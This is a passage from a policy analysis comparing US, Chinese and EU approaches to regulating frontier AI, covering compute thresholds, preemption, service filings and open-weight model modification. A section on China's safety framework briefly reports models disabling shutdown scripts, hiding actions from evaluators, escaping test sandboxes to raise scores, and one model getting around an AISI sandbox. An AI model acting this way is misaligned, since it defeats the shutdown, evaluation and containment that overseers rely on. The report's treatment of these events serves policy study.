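The FRONTIER Act creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who may raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. This is odd, because the bill also tells the Under Secretary to take better algorithms into account and to set the threshold so that it covers the models that pose catastrophic risk. If models trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP became dangerous, only Congress could lower the threshold to cover them.

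Alder's second model, trained from scratch with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, would therefore fall outside the bill, as it falls outside California's law. The one exception is for models derived from an earlier model. If the Secretary issues an emergency order against Alder's first model, the order also covers any version that Alder fine-tunes from it and any later model trained substantially on its outputs, so it would cover a distilled model however little compute that model took. The exception applies only if the first model is dangerous enough to justify an order.

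### Anthropic's lower threshold

Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed covering large developers' models from 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act. When Politico published the draft bill, the company called its contents "sensible policies" but did not explain the lower threshold. In December it disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which is a good reason for the lower threshold, whether or not it was the original one. A threshold of 10^25 would cover Alder's second model, for example.

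David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). At the prices estimated earlier, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million to $16 million, which many start-ups could afford. Limiting the rules to large developers answers most of this objection for now. But a start-up that grows into a large developer would then face evaluations that Anthropic already has the staff and money to handle.

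Companies that help write the law may also give themselves an advantage in less visible ways. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, argues that such proposals tend to set requirements that the company can meet. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has tried to shape the rules, publishing a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

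The compute threshold is weak evidence of self-interest, because a lower threshold covers more of Anthropic's own models. The criticism is stronger against the power to block a model. Under Anthropic's draft, before blocking a model, the government would have to show a court a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act uses similar numbers but covers more kinds of harm, including chemical and nuclear weapons, and would let the Secretary issue an order first and defend it in court later.

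Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thinks Anthropic's draft AI bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The draft would also override some state laws. After the backlash, Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

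### Which state laws would survive

In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July to drop the moratorium. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with those laws could lose some broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order also called for a bill in Congress to override state AI laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. New York and Illinois still went ahead with their frontier laws.

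The Great American AI Act draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could have continued to regulate how people use AI. This division is appealing because a developer trains one model for the whole country, and fifty sets of rules on training could conflict. States also already regulate hiring, insurance and medicine.

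A rule on development can be meant mainly to protect users, and a rule on use can force a developer to change its model. For example, if a state bans hiring software that ranks women below equally qualified men, Alder may have to retrain its model before a bank can lawfully use it for hiring, even though the law regulates a use rather than training.

California's AB 2013 is hard to classify for the opposite reason. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether the data contain copyrighted works or personal information. It looks like a rule on development because the duty falls on developers and concerns training. But it applies when a company offers a system to the public in California, and the summary works much like a label, informing customers and copyright holders about what the system was trained on. Trahan's office expected the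 June draft to override the law, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, avoids much of this difficulty by listing three subjects on which states may not impose new duties on developers: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and reports of safety incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. AB 2013 would probably survive, because its disclosures have little to do with catastrophic risk. The whistleblower protections in the California and Illinois frontier laws would probably survive too, because they are not on the list.

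The narrower wording could still block state rules on models that the federal law would not cover, such as Alder's second model. Suppose California closed the gap that this model falls into by extending its framework rules to every foundation model from a large frontier developer. The bill blocks state rules about the catastrophic risks of "an AI model", without a compute threshold, so Alder could argue that it blocks this extension. California could reply that the bill defines catastrophic risk as something only frontier models cause. California's case would be weaker on incident reports, because that part of the bill refers to "catastrophic harm", which the bill does not define.

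The July bill would override state law without delay and, unlike the June draft, with no end date. But it would give large developers at least a year to publish a federal safety framework. California could therefore lose the power to enforce its own framework rules long before the federal ones applied.

These problems may no longer matter much. The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised bill would all leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable political shift. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). A federal minimum removes most of the need to separate development from use, since a state could regulate either. But developers would lose the single national standard that made a federal law attractive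 to many of them.

### What the executive branch has done without a statute

In early June 2026, days before the Great American AI Act draft appeared, Trump signed another executive order, on AI innovation and security. It set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. This was a change of direction, because less than three months earlier the White House had urged Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI.

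The reviews may not be voluntary in practice. In August Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said the administration was holding back frontier releases on criteria it had not specified. Hashim and colleagues, in a press account rather than an official one, support the main part of this claim. They describe the MONITOR Act's requirement of approval before release as, in effect, a formal version of the administration's current approach. The criteria do not appear to be public.

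The White House has also begun to set duties for developers. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced in October, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. No federal statute requires such audits, and Illinois will not require them until 2028.

The advantage of acting without a statute is speed. The government can respond to a new model within days, whether or not it was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. But developers cannot tell in advance what will trigger a delay, and outsiders cannot check whether the government treats companies equally. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may also be reluctant to challenge a decision in court. LawAI criticises an earlier federal action against an AI company for resting on doubtful authority and lacking due process, and wants Congress to fix the problem.

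The FRONTIER Act as introduced would replace much of this informal power. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, first with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days and then with a final order lasting 90 days, renewable if the danger continued. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on that ground. A final order would need written reasons, and the developer could ask for a hearing and then go to court. An administration could still try to avoid these limits by giving a different reason, such as a less immediate threat to national security.

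### Where the bills stood in December

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that H.R. 9925 went to two House committees the day it was introduced. It does not appear to have left them. One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to amend and vote on it in September, and to add rules on containing models during tests, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Eleven other AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

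The Great American AI Act draft survives mainly through the FRONTIER Act. Trahan was still talking to Obernolte about her revised version in early December, but he had not formally joined it. The SAFE AI Act was a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, and the MONITOR Act was a new Senate bill. Anthropic's draft had no known sponsor. Senate negotiators had also been working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

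Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again in the new Congress, which Democrats will control. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act quickly, most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it became law, though the power to halt a model in an emergency would begin almost at once. If algorithms keep becoming six times as efficient each year, developers could by then match today's models with about a fifteenth of the compute.

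## What do China's rules regulate?

China's binding rules apply when a company offers an AI service to the public, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. Most of the American bills instead use a compute threshold to determine which models they cover. In China, the company that provides the service has most of the duties and must fulfil many of them before launch. This resembles use-based regulation, except that coverage depends mainly on who can use the service rather than what they use it for.

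### The measures in order

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, has issued most of the rules, often jointly with other authorities.

| Measure | Start | Trigger | Who has the main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Using such an algorithm in an online service | The company that runs the service |
| Provisions on "deep synthesis" | January 2023 | Offering technology that generates or alters text, images, voices or video online | Service providers, their technical suppliers and users |
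| Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | The service provider |
| Measures on labelling | September 2025 | Generating or spreading AI-made content online | Service providers and platforms |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | None specific to AI | The state |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Developing or running an agent | Developers and providers, through guidance |

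The rules on recommendation algorithms came first and cover what people see online, such as the order of items in a news feed. The rules on deep synthesis followed and cover deepfakes. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* explains that providers must verify their users' identities, for example by phone number, before giving them access.

The Interim Measures, which came eight months after ChatGPT, place a lot of responsibility on providers. According to AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), providers are liable as producers of online content and must stop illegal output, retrain the model to correct it and report it to the authorities. They must also use lawful training data and take steps against discrimination. Forbidden content includes incitement to subversion, obscenity and "fake and harmful information".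 Zou and Zhang, legal and media scholars in Sydney and Beijing, find that the measures deal particularly with the safety of information content.

Since September 2025, China has required AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that China regulates AI output more completely than any other jurisdiction the paper compares.

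The sentence on AI in Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, quoted in *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a study of AI agents, directs the state to improve ethics standards, risk monitoring and safety assessments. It does not itself give developers a new duty, although *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a paper on managing the identities of AI systems, describes the law as requiring these measures. The amendment also extends the law to foreigners whose activities endanger China's network security.

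In late 2025 the CAC was also planning measures on "anthropomorphic" services, such as AI companions, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025). The December 2025 draft would have required a security assessment when such a service launched, and again when it reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. These thresholds measure scale by number of users rather than by compute.

The May 2026 guidelines on agents tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. *Boiling the Frog* describes the policy as tiered by setting and potential impact, with self-assessment and industry self-regulation for everyday uses such as office work. No binding rule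 seems to deal with what agents do, as opposed to what they write. But an agent that generates text for the public is also a generative AI service, and its provider has the usual duties, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* goes too far in concluding that the rules do not cover agents at all.

### How a company files a service

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". A company first has to decide whether its service qualifies, but the measures do not define the phrase. A 2018 regulation lists examples such as forums, chat rooms and livestreams, plus a general category for services that let people express opinions or could mobilise them. A public chatbot easily fits this description. A tool that removes noise from recordings probably doesn't, though a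 cautious company might still ask the regulator.

The filing requirement also depends on whose model the service uses. A company that calls a model another company has already filed, for example through an API, only has to register with the local cyberspace office, while one that runs its own model needs a national filing. Under a 2024 technical document on security assessments, providers that build on someone else's foundation model are supposed to use a filed one, so a start-up should not build a public chatbot on an unfiled foreign model.

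The company must then assess the service. A 2025 national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has become the benchmark for this in practice, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026). The 2024 document, its predecessor, shows how the question sets work:

- The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. It needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks that concern socialist values or discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other 14. It draws 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
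- A second set has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. It must refuse at least 95% of those sampled.
- A third set has at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, culture and politics. It may refuse no more than 5% of those sampled.

Because of the third set, a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything sensitive. The company must also check samples of its training data.

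These tests are much better suited to harms that come from many ordinary answers than to a rare catastrophe, because a model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. They also measure whether a model refuses, not what it could do if someone removed its safeguards. A model that could explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous but always refuses would look the same as one that couldn't explain it.

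After the assessment, the company files through its provincial cyberspace office, and the national CAC completes the filing. The company must also file its algorithm with the national CAC under the 2022 rules, so lawyers at Fangda Partners call this "dual filing" (Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*). Once the service is running, it must display the name of its model and its filing or registration number.

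A company that has to file cannot lawfully open its service to the public without the assessment. The process therefore works much like approval before launch, even though a filing is formally lighter than a licence.

The register has grown quickly. By 31 October 2026, it listed 1,245 filed services and 955 locally registered applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025 there were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC added 497 filings in those ten months, more than the 446 in all of 2025. The 133 services filed in September and October included three that run on phones and one human-like interactive service.

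This breadth is the best argument for the Chinese approach. A developer like DeepSeek might escape the compute, revenue and spending triggers discussed earlier, but under the Interim Measures a small company with an efficient model has to file a public chatbot with regulators, just like a large one. Regulators can also require a provider to explain its training data and algorithms, and can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation. California's SB 53, by contrast, does not require a model to pass any test before release.

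### What falls outside

The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The law firm Slaughter and May lists this exemption and a new section supporting innovation among the notable changes from the April 2023 draft. Technologies aimed at users outside China are also exempt, according to China Briefing's *How to Interpret China’s First Effort to Regulate Generative AI Measures*. If a foreign service reaches users in China and breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked.

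Suppose that Alder, the hypothetical developer from earlier, were a Chinese company.

| What Alder or its customer does | Is a generative AI filing needed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Alder trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP | No | Training is not a public service |
| Alder's engineers use the model for four months | No | Internal use is exempt |
| Alder opens a chatbot to the Chinese public | Yes | It offers a service that can influence opinion |
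| Alder offers the chatbot only to users abroad | Probably not | The public in mainland China has no access |
| Alder publishes the weights on a foreign website | Probably not | It publishes a file and runs no service |
| A Chinese bank ranks job applicants with the model | Probably not | The bank's staff use it, not the public |

It is least certain whether the Interim Measures apply to a company that publishes model weights on a foreign site. They count a company as a provider if it offers a service through an API "and other means", which might include letting people in China download the weights. Anyone who then used the weights to build a public chatbot in China would have to file it, but the measures do not place that duty on users abroad.

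The rules can still affect how Alder trains its model. If it plans to open a chatbot in September, it has good reason to collect lawful data in January, because a problem found in the assessment could force it to retrain the model. This partly answers the usual objection that rules triggered at release come too late. But the assessment gives Alder little reason to vet its staff, protect its research secrets or limit what its agents can do inside the company, since the question sets test none of these. If Alder never planned a public service in China, it would also have less reason to choose its data carefully, though data protection law would still apply.

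The attack on Hugging Face began during testing. If a Chinese developer had run the same tests, the Interim Measures would not have required it to contain or monitor its agents. China's cybersecurity and computer crime laws could apply to the attack itself, but mostly after the damage was done.

Ethics review can apply earlier in development. *Boiling the Frog* notes that China's AI ethics review system applies broadly to systems and models, and since 2023 the national rules on ethics review have covered research as well as products. Institutions mostly review their own projects, with outside experts for a few sensitive kinds, such as highly autonomous decision systems that could affect safety or health. A conscientious committee could stop a reckless experiment, but review is a weak safeguard against a company in a hurry because the committee usually belongs to the company.

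### Frontier risks in official guidance

Chinese officials take the dangers of very capable models seriously, and their guidance has become more specific each year. In September 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the first AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance. It warned that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. It also covered the misuse of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, put more emphasis on open-source models and introduced a way to grade risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

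By the time version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026, some of these risks had become real. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their actions from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. The last closely matches the Hugging Face attack, although the passage doesn't name a company. TC260 also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement. Chinese models have caused concern as well. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a testing sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute.

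Version 3.0 would grade risk by the setting in which people use the AI (a use trigger), its level of intelligence (a capability trigger) and the scale of its use (a measure of impact). TC260 also wants to give separate responsibilities to developers, service providers and users. A law built this way could cover a very capable model in a harmless setting, or a modest model that hundreds of millions of people rely on. It would first need definite thresholds and a way to measure "level of intelligence", which is hard in any country.

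But the framework is guidance. In 杭州网's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a reprint of a state television interview, Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, calls it a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies. A company that ignored it might find its next filing harder, so calling it "voluntary" may understate its influence. The public cannot easily tell which recommendations regulators enforce.

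As of early December 2026, no binding Chinese rule appears to use training compute or a tested dangerous capability as a trigger. The closest is the filing of generative AI services, which *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* describes as focusing on the technical capabilities of large models. The regulator has to examine the model behind a service, but only because the company wants to offer the service to the public. A more capable model does not lead to a heavier class of duties.

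Testing is also incomplete. Officials want companies to assess themselves, third parties to check the results and regulators to review a sample. But Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's office acknowledged in September that regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards was still lacking, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment sees similar gaps in the science of evaluation, and thinks China will need much better testing to make frontier AI safer without heavy regulation.

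### What Chinese scholars would regulate

Wen argues that agents have changed what regulation has to cover. Internet regulation used to deal with behaviour and information that people brought online from the physical world, but agents now act online in ways that have consequences offline. This is a good reason to doubt that content tests are enough, since an agent can empty a bank account without producing any prohibited content.

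Other scholars have proposed regulating more than services. In 2023 Zhang Linghan, also of China University of Political Science and Law, argued for separate rules for foundation models, specialised models and the services built on them. She thought the existing categories of provider, technical supporter and user were a poor fit for generative AI. In 2024 a group she belonged to drafted a model law on AI with extra duties for "critical AI", which would include foundation models above some level of compute, parameters or use. Those duties would have brought China closer to the EU's approach.

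An earlier draft, from a team led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, used a "negative list" of risky AI. A company would need a permit to develop anything on the list or offer it to others. This could cover a dangerous model during training and internal use, provided the government had listed it in advance. It would also burden research much more than the Interim Measures, which exempt research partly to encourage it.

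Neither scholarly draft has become law, and the government has not publicly committed to either. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. The government could also extend the existing filing system to large developers' internal use of AI without adopting a compute threshold.

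## Who is responsible once weights are public or a model is modified?

China's filing rules apply to the company that runs a public chatbot, even if someone else built the model. The European and American rules on frontier models place most duties on the developer. This makes sense while the developer controls the model, but a developer that publishes the weights gives up most of that control.

### What publication changes

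*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that August and which people download more than 3 million times a month.

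A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban customers and fix a faulty filter for everyone at once. It can't do any of this with a copy running on somebody else's computer. The developer can stop offering the download, which makes the model harder to find, but people can keep using and sharing the copies they have. They can also modify the weights and publish the new version.

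Open models often pass through several organisations before they affect anyone. Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer from earlier, publishes its model. A start-up in another country fine-tunes it, a volunteer merges the result with a third model, and a bank uses the merged model to rank job applicants. If the bank's tool discriminates or contains a hidden backdoor, it may be very hard to find out whose change caused the problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the misuse of open-weight models a shared international concern, since a release in one country reaches all the others.

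### How well safeguards survive

Once a model's weights are public, safeguards outside the model, such as filters on questions and answers, work only if the user chooses to keep them. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a little more durable, but people with the weights can often reverse it easily, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can only hope to make this expensive. People have already published thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

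Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that a model has less to reveal if someone removes its refusals. In some studies filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, but one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole field of science, and less well for narrow topics or for behaviors such as refusing harmful requests. It may not suit hacking at all, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. One filtering method took less than 1% of the compute used for training, though it discarded many harmless documents.

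Since filtering happens before training, a law whose duties begin at release comes too late to require it.

### How far open models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate. Raschka takes an open model's score on an index of many tests and finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grows each day until someone publishes a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

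Other measures give somewhat larger gaps:

- Epoch AI found an average of four months on its Capabilities Index in the first part of 2026.
- For cybersecurity, AISI found a gap of 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports the October figure for GLM-5.3, a model from China's Z.ai.
- The US government's CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

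The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers can't train for as easily. All of these figures leave out closed models that developers have not released.

Open models may not soon match every advance, even if they are a few months behind. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 in July and found that it was still significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cybersecurity.

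These figures support Kapoor and Narayanan's point that restricting closed models gains little time. The delay may be only three to eight months, which AISI treats as time for defenders to prepare. Some open models are already useful to attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October test in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to create working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

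### Model rules work best before release

A rule on models can require the developer to test a model before publishing it. For open weights, the tests should include versions without safeguards, since some users will run those. A regulator could also ask for a staged release, in which the developer offers limited access first and publishes the weights only if no serious problems turn up.

After release, the same rule has much less effect. The European Commission can order a developer to recall a model from the EU market, which includes websites where people download weights. A recall could therefore remove the model from Hugging Face, but not from the computers of people who already have it.

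Compute thresholds can miss many of the best open models, because these have taken relatively little compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot published in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. It scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, while xAI's closed Grok 4 scored 147 with perhaps 86 times as much compute (the estimate for Grok 4 is speculative). DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 took even less compute than Kimi K2.5. All three Chinese models are below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and California's higher one. Some of their successors may be above the EU's threshold, but Epoch AI gives no compute figure for several of them.

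The threshold also determines who benefits from the EU's open-source exemption. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the developer of a qualifying open-source model does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or prepare documentation for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it does not need a representative there either. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

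To qualify, a developer must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use, and must not charge for the model. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires large companies to get separate permission. The licence may forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, provided the restriction is proportionate.

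The exemption does not cover models in the systemic-risk class. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is presumed to belong to that class and so cannot use the exemption. Kimi K2.5 is newer and stronger, but it may have lighter duties. It could use the exemption if its licence qualifies, unless the Commission found that it had high-impact capabilities or designated it as a systemic-risk model.

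The Commission reasons that openness already provides much of the transparency that the documents would. That is true of the weights, which anyone can study, but less true of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full information about data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The missing representative may matter more in practice, because if a small foreign developer publishes a harmful model, the Commission might have nobody in Europe to contact.

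### Developer rules bind the first publisher

A law on developers can govern the decision to publish a model's weights. It might require the board to approve the release, or make the company explain why it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. Such a law can apply regardless of the model's training compute. It would probably cover Ergo, because Amazon is a very large company.

But such a law has little power over Moonshot. If the United States had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, anyone who wanted a strong open model could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher. The law would do more good if an American developer planned to publish a model much stronger than every existing open one.

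A law on developers also misses people who modify models, because modification is cheap. Training Llama 3.1 405B on another billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, which costs about $1,700 to $3,900 at the prices estimated earlier. No plausible threshold for research spending or revenue would cover someone who spent that little.

Under the EU's rules, if a developer abroad clearly excludes the European market and another company builds the model into a product there anyway, that company takes over the duties of the model's provider. This gives the regulator a company it can hold responsible, although one that only downloaded the model may know little about how the developer trained it.

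### Use rules and anonymous users

Rules on uses are easiest to apply to open-weight models when the user is an ordinary organisation. A bank that ranks job applicants with Kimi K3.1 Pro has its usual duties because it chose to use the model, so nobody needs to work out who fine-tuned it.

The bank may find those duties harder to meet, though. Rules on high-risk uses require documentation and testing, and under the EU's open-source exemption the developer may not have to supply documents made for this purpose. The bank would have to rely on whatever the developer had published and test the rest itself.

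Use rules do not help against a criminal who runs a modified model at home. The criminal breaks the law, but no company sees the requests, and the police may not know that an AI model was involved. Cloud companies may not see anything either, because the criminal can use their own hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

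### When a modifier becomes the provider

The EU has the most explicit rule on modified models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

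For Llama 3.1 405B the line is

(3.8 × 10^25) / 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

With the usual formula, fine-tuning all 405 billion parameters on one billion tokens takes

6 × (405 × 10^9) × 10^9 ≈ 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP

This is about 0.006% of the original compute. The company would need around 5.2 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, a third of what Meta used to train the model.

If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is any other general-purpose model. Both fallback figures are at or below what the real figure would give, so a modifier gains nothing by not knowing it.

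A modifier that exceeds the threshold has duties only for its own changes. It must document the modification and the new training data, for example, but not the history of the whole model. If the original was a systemic-risk model, however, the Commission presumes the new version is one too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks.

Under the rule, almost everyone who adapts a model avoids becoming a provider, including a hospital that fine-tunes one on its radiology images. The European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, according to its *General FAQ*. Without a rule like this, thousands of researchers and small businesses might have to produce the same documentation as Meta, and many would probably stop publishing their work.

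But the compute threshold only measures how much compute a modification used, and some dangerous modifications use very little. Someone could strip the safeguards from Llama 3.1 405B with a tiny fraction of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold can also miss large gains in ability. The reinforcement learning that made R1-Zero so much better at mathematics than DeepSeek-V3 used only about a fifth of V3's original training compute. If another company had done this, it would have stayed under the threshold.

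Compute can also build up without any single company exceeding the threshold for modifications. If three companies in turn each add 30% of the original compute, they nearly double the total. Or suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total now exceeds the threshold for systemic risk, but the second company has added only 22% of the original compute, so based on compute alone, neither company has to notify anyone.

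The Commission could respond that the figure is only an indication, and that the test is whether capabilities or systemic risk have changed. The guidelines are also not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Even so, most companies will consider only the figure.

For systemic-risk models, the guidelines imply that the original developer should foresee how smaller modifications will alter the risks. They justify the modifier's duties on the grounds that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee the effects of a very large modification. On this reading, Meta has to consider what happens when people remove Llama's safeguards, since this is predictable. Nobody has an equivalent duty for models below the threshold.

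### California's two approaches

Under the final version of California's vetoed SB 1047, quoted in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a modified model would have been covered in its own right if somebody fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million. At the prices estimated earlier, that much compute cost between $21 million and $48 million, so the cost condition would have made no difference at first. If the fine-tuning fell below these thresholds, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that modified copies did not cause critical harm. The rule made responsibility clear, but it worried developers of open models, who cannot control what others do with copies.

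For an original model trained with 10^26 FLOP, California's line was 30% of the original compute, close to the EU's one third. The two diverge for larger models. If a developer published a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, the EU's line would be 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, so a company could add more compute than California requires for a whole frontier model and still not become a provider under the EU's rules. The Commission argues that the line should be relative because training on the same data takes more compute with a larger model, so a fixed line would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size.

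SB 53 has no separate threshold for companies that modify existing models. It adds the compute used in later fine-tuning to that of the original training run, which works well when a developer keeps improving its own model. The law is less clear when a start-up fine-tunes another company's frontier model. The new version is still a frontier model, but the start-up probably isn't a frontier developer, because it has not itself used 10^26 FLOP. Even if it were, the main duties would not apply until its revenue passed $500 million.

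The table applies the three rules to another company that starts from an existing model. Alder's model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

| What the other company does | EU guidelines | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B on one billion tokens | Not a provider | Not covered | Not covered |
| Adds 4 × 10^25 FLOP to Alder's model | Not a provider, since the line is 6.7 × 10^25 | Covered | A frontier model, but the company probably has no duties |
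| Adds 8 × 10^25 FLOP to Alder's model | Provider of a systemic-risk model | Covered | A frontier model, but the company probably has no duties |
| Distils Alder's model into a new one with 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Provider of a new model, probably with only the lighter duties | Not covered | Not covered |

### Why distillation is hard to cover

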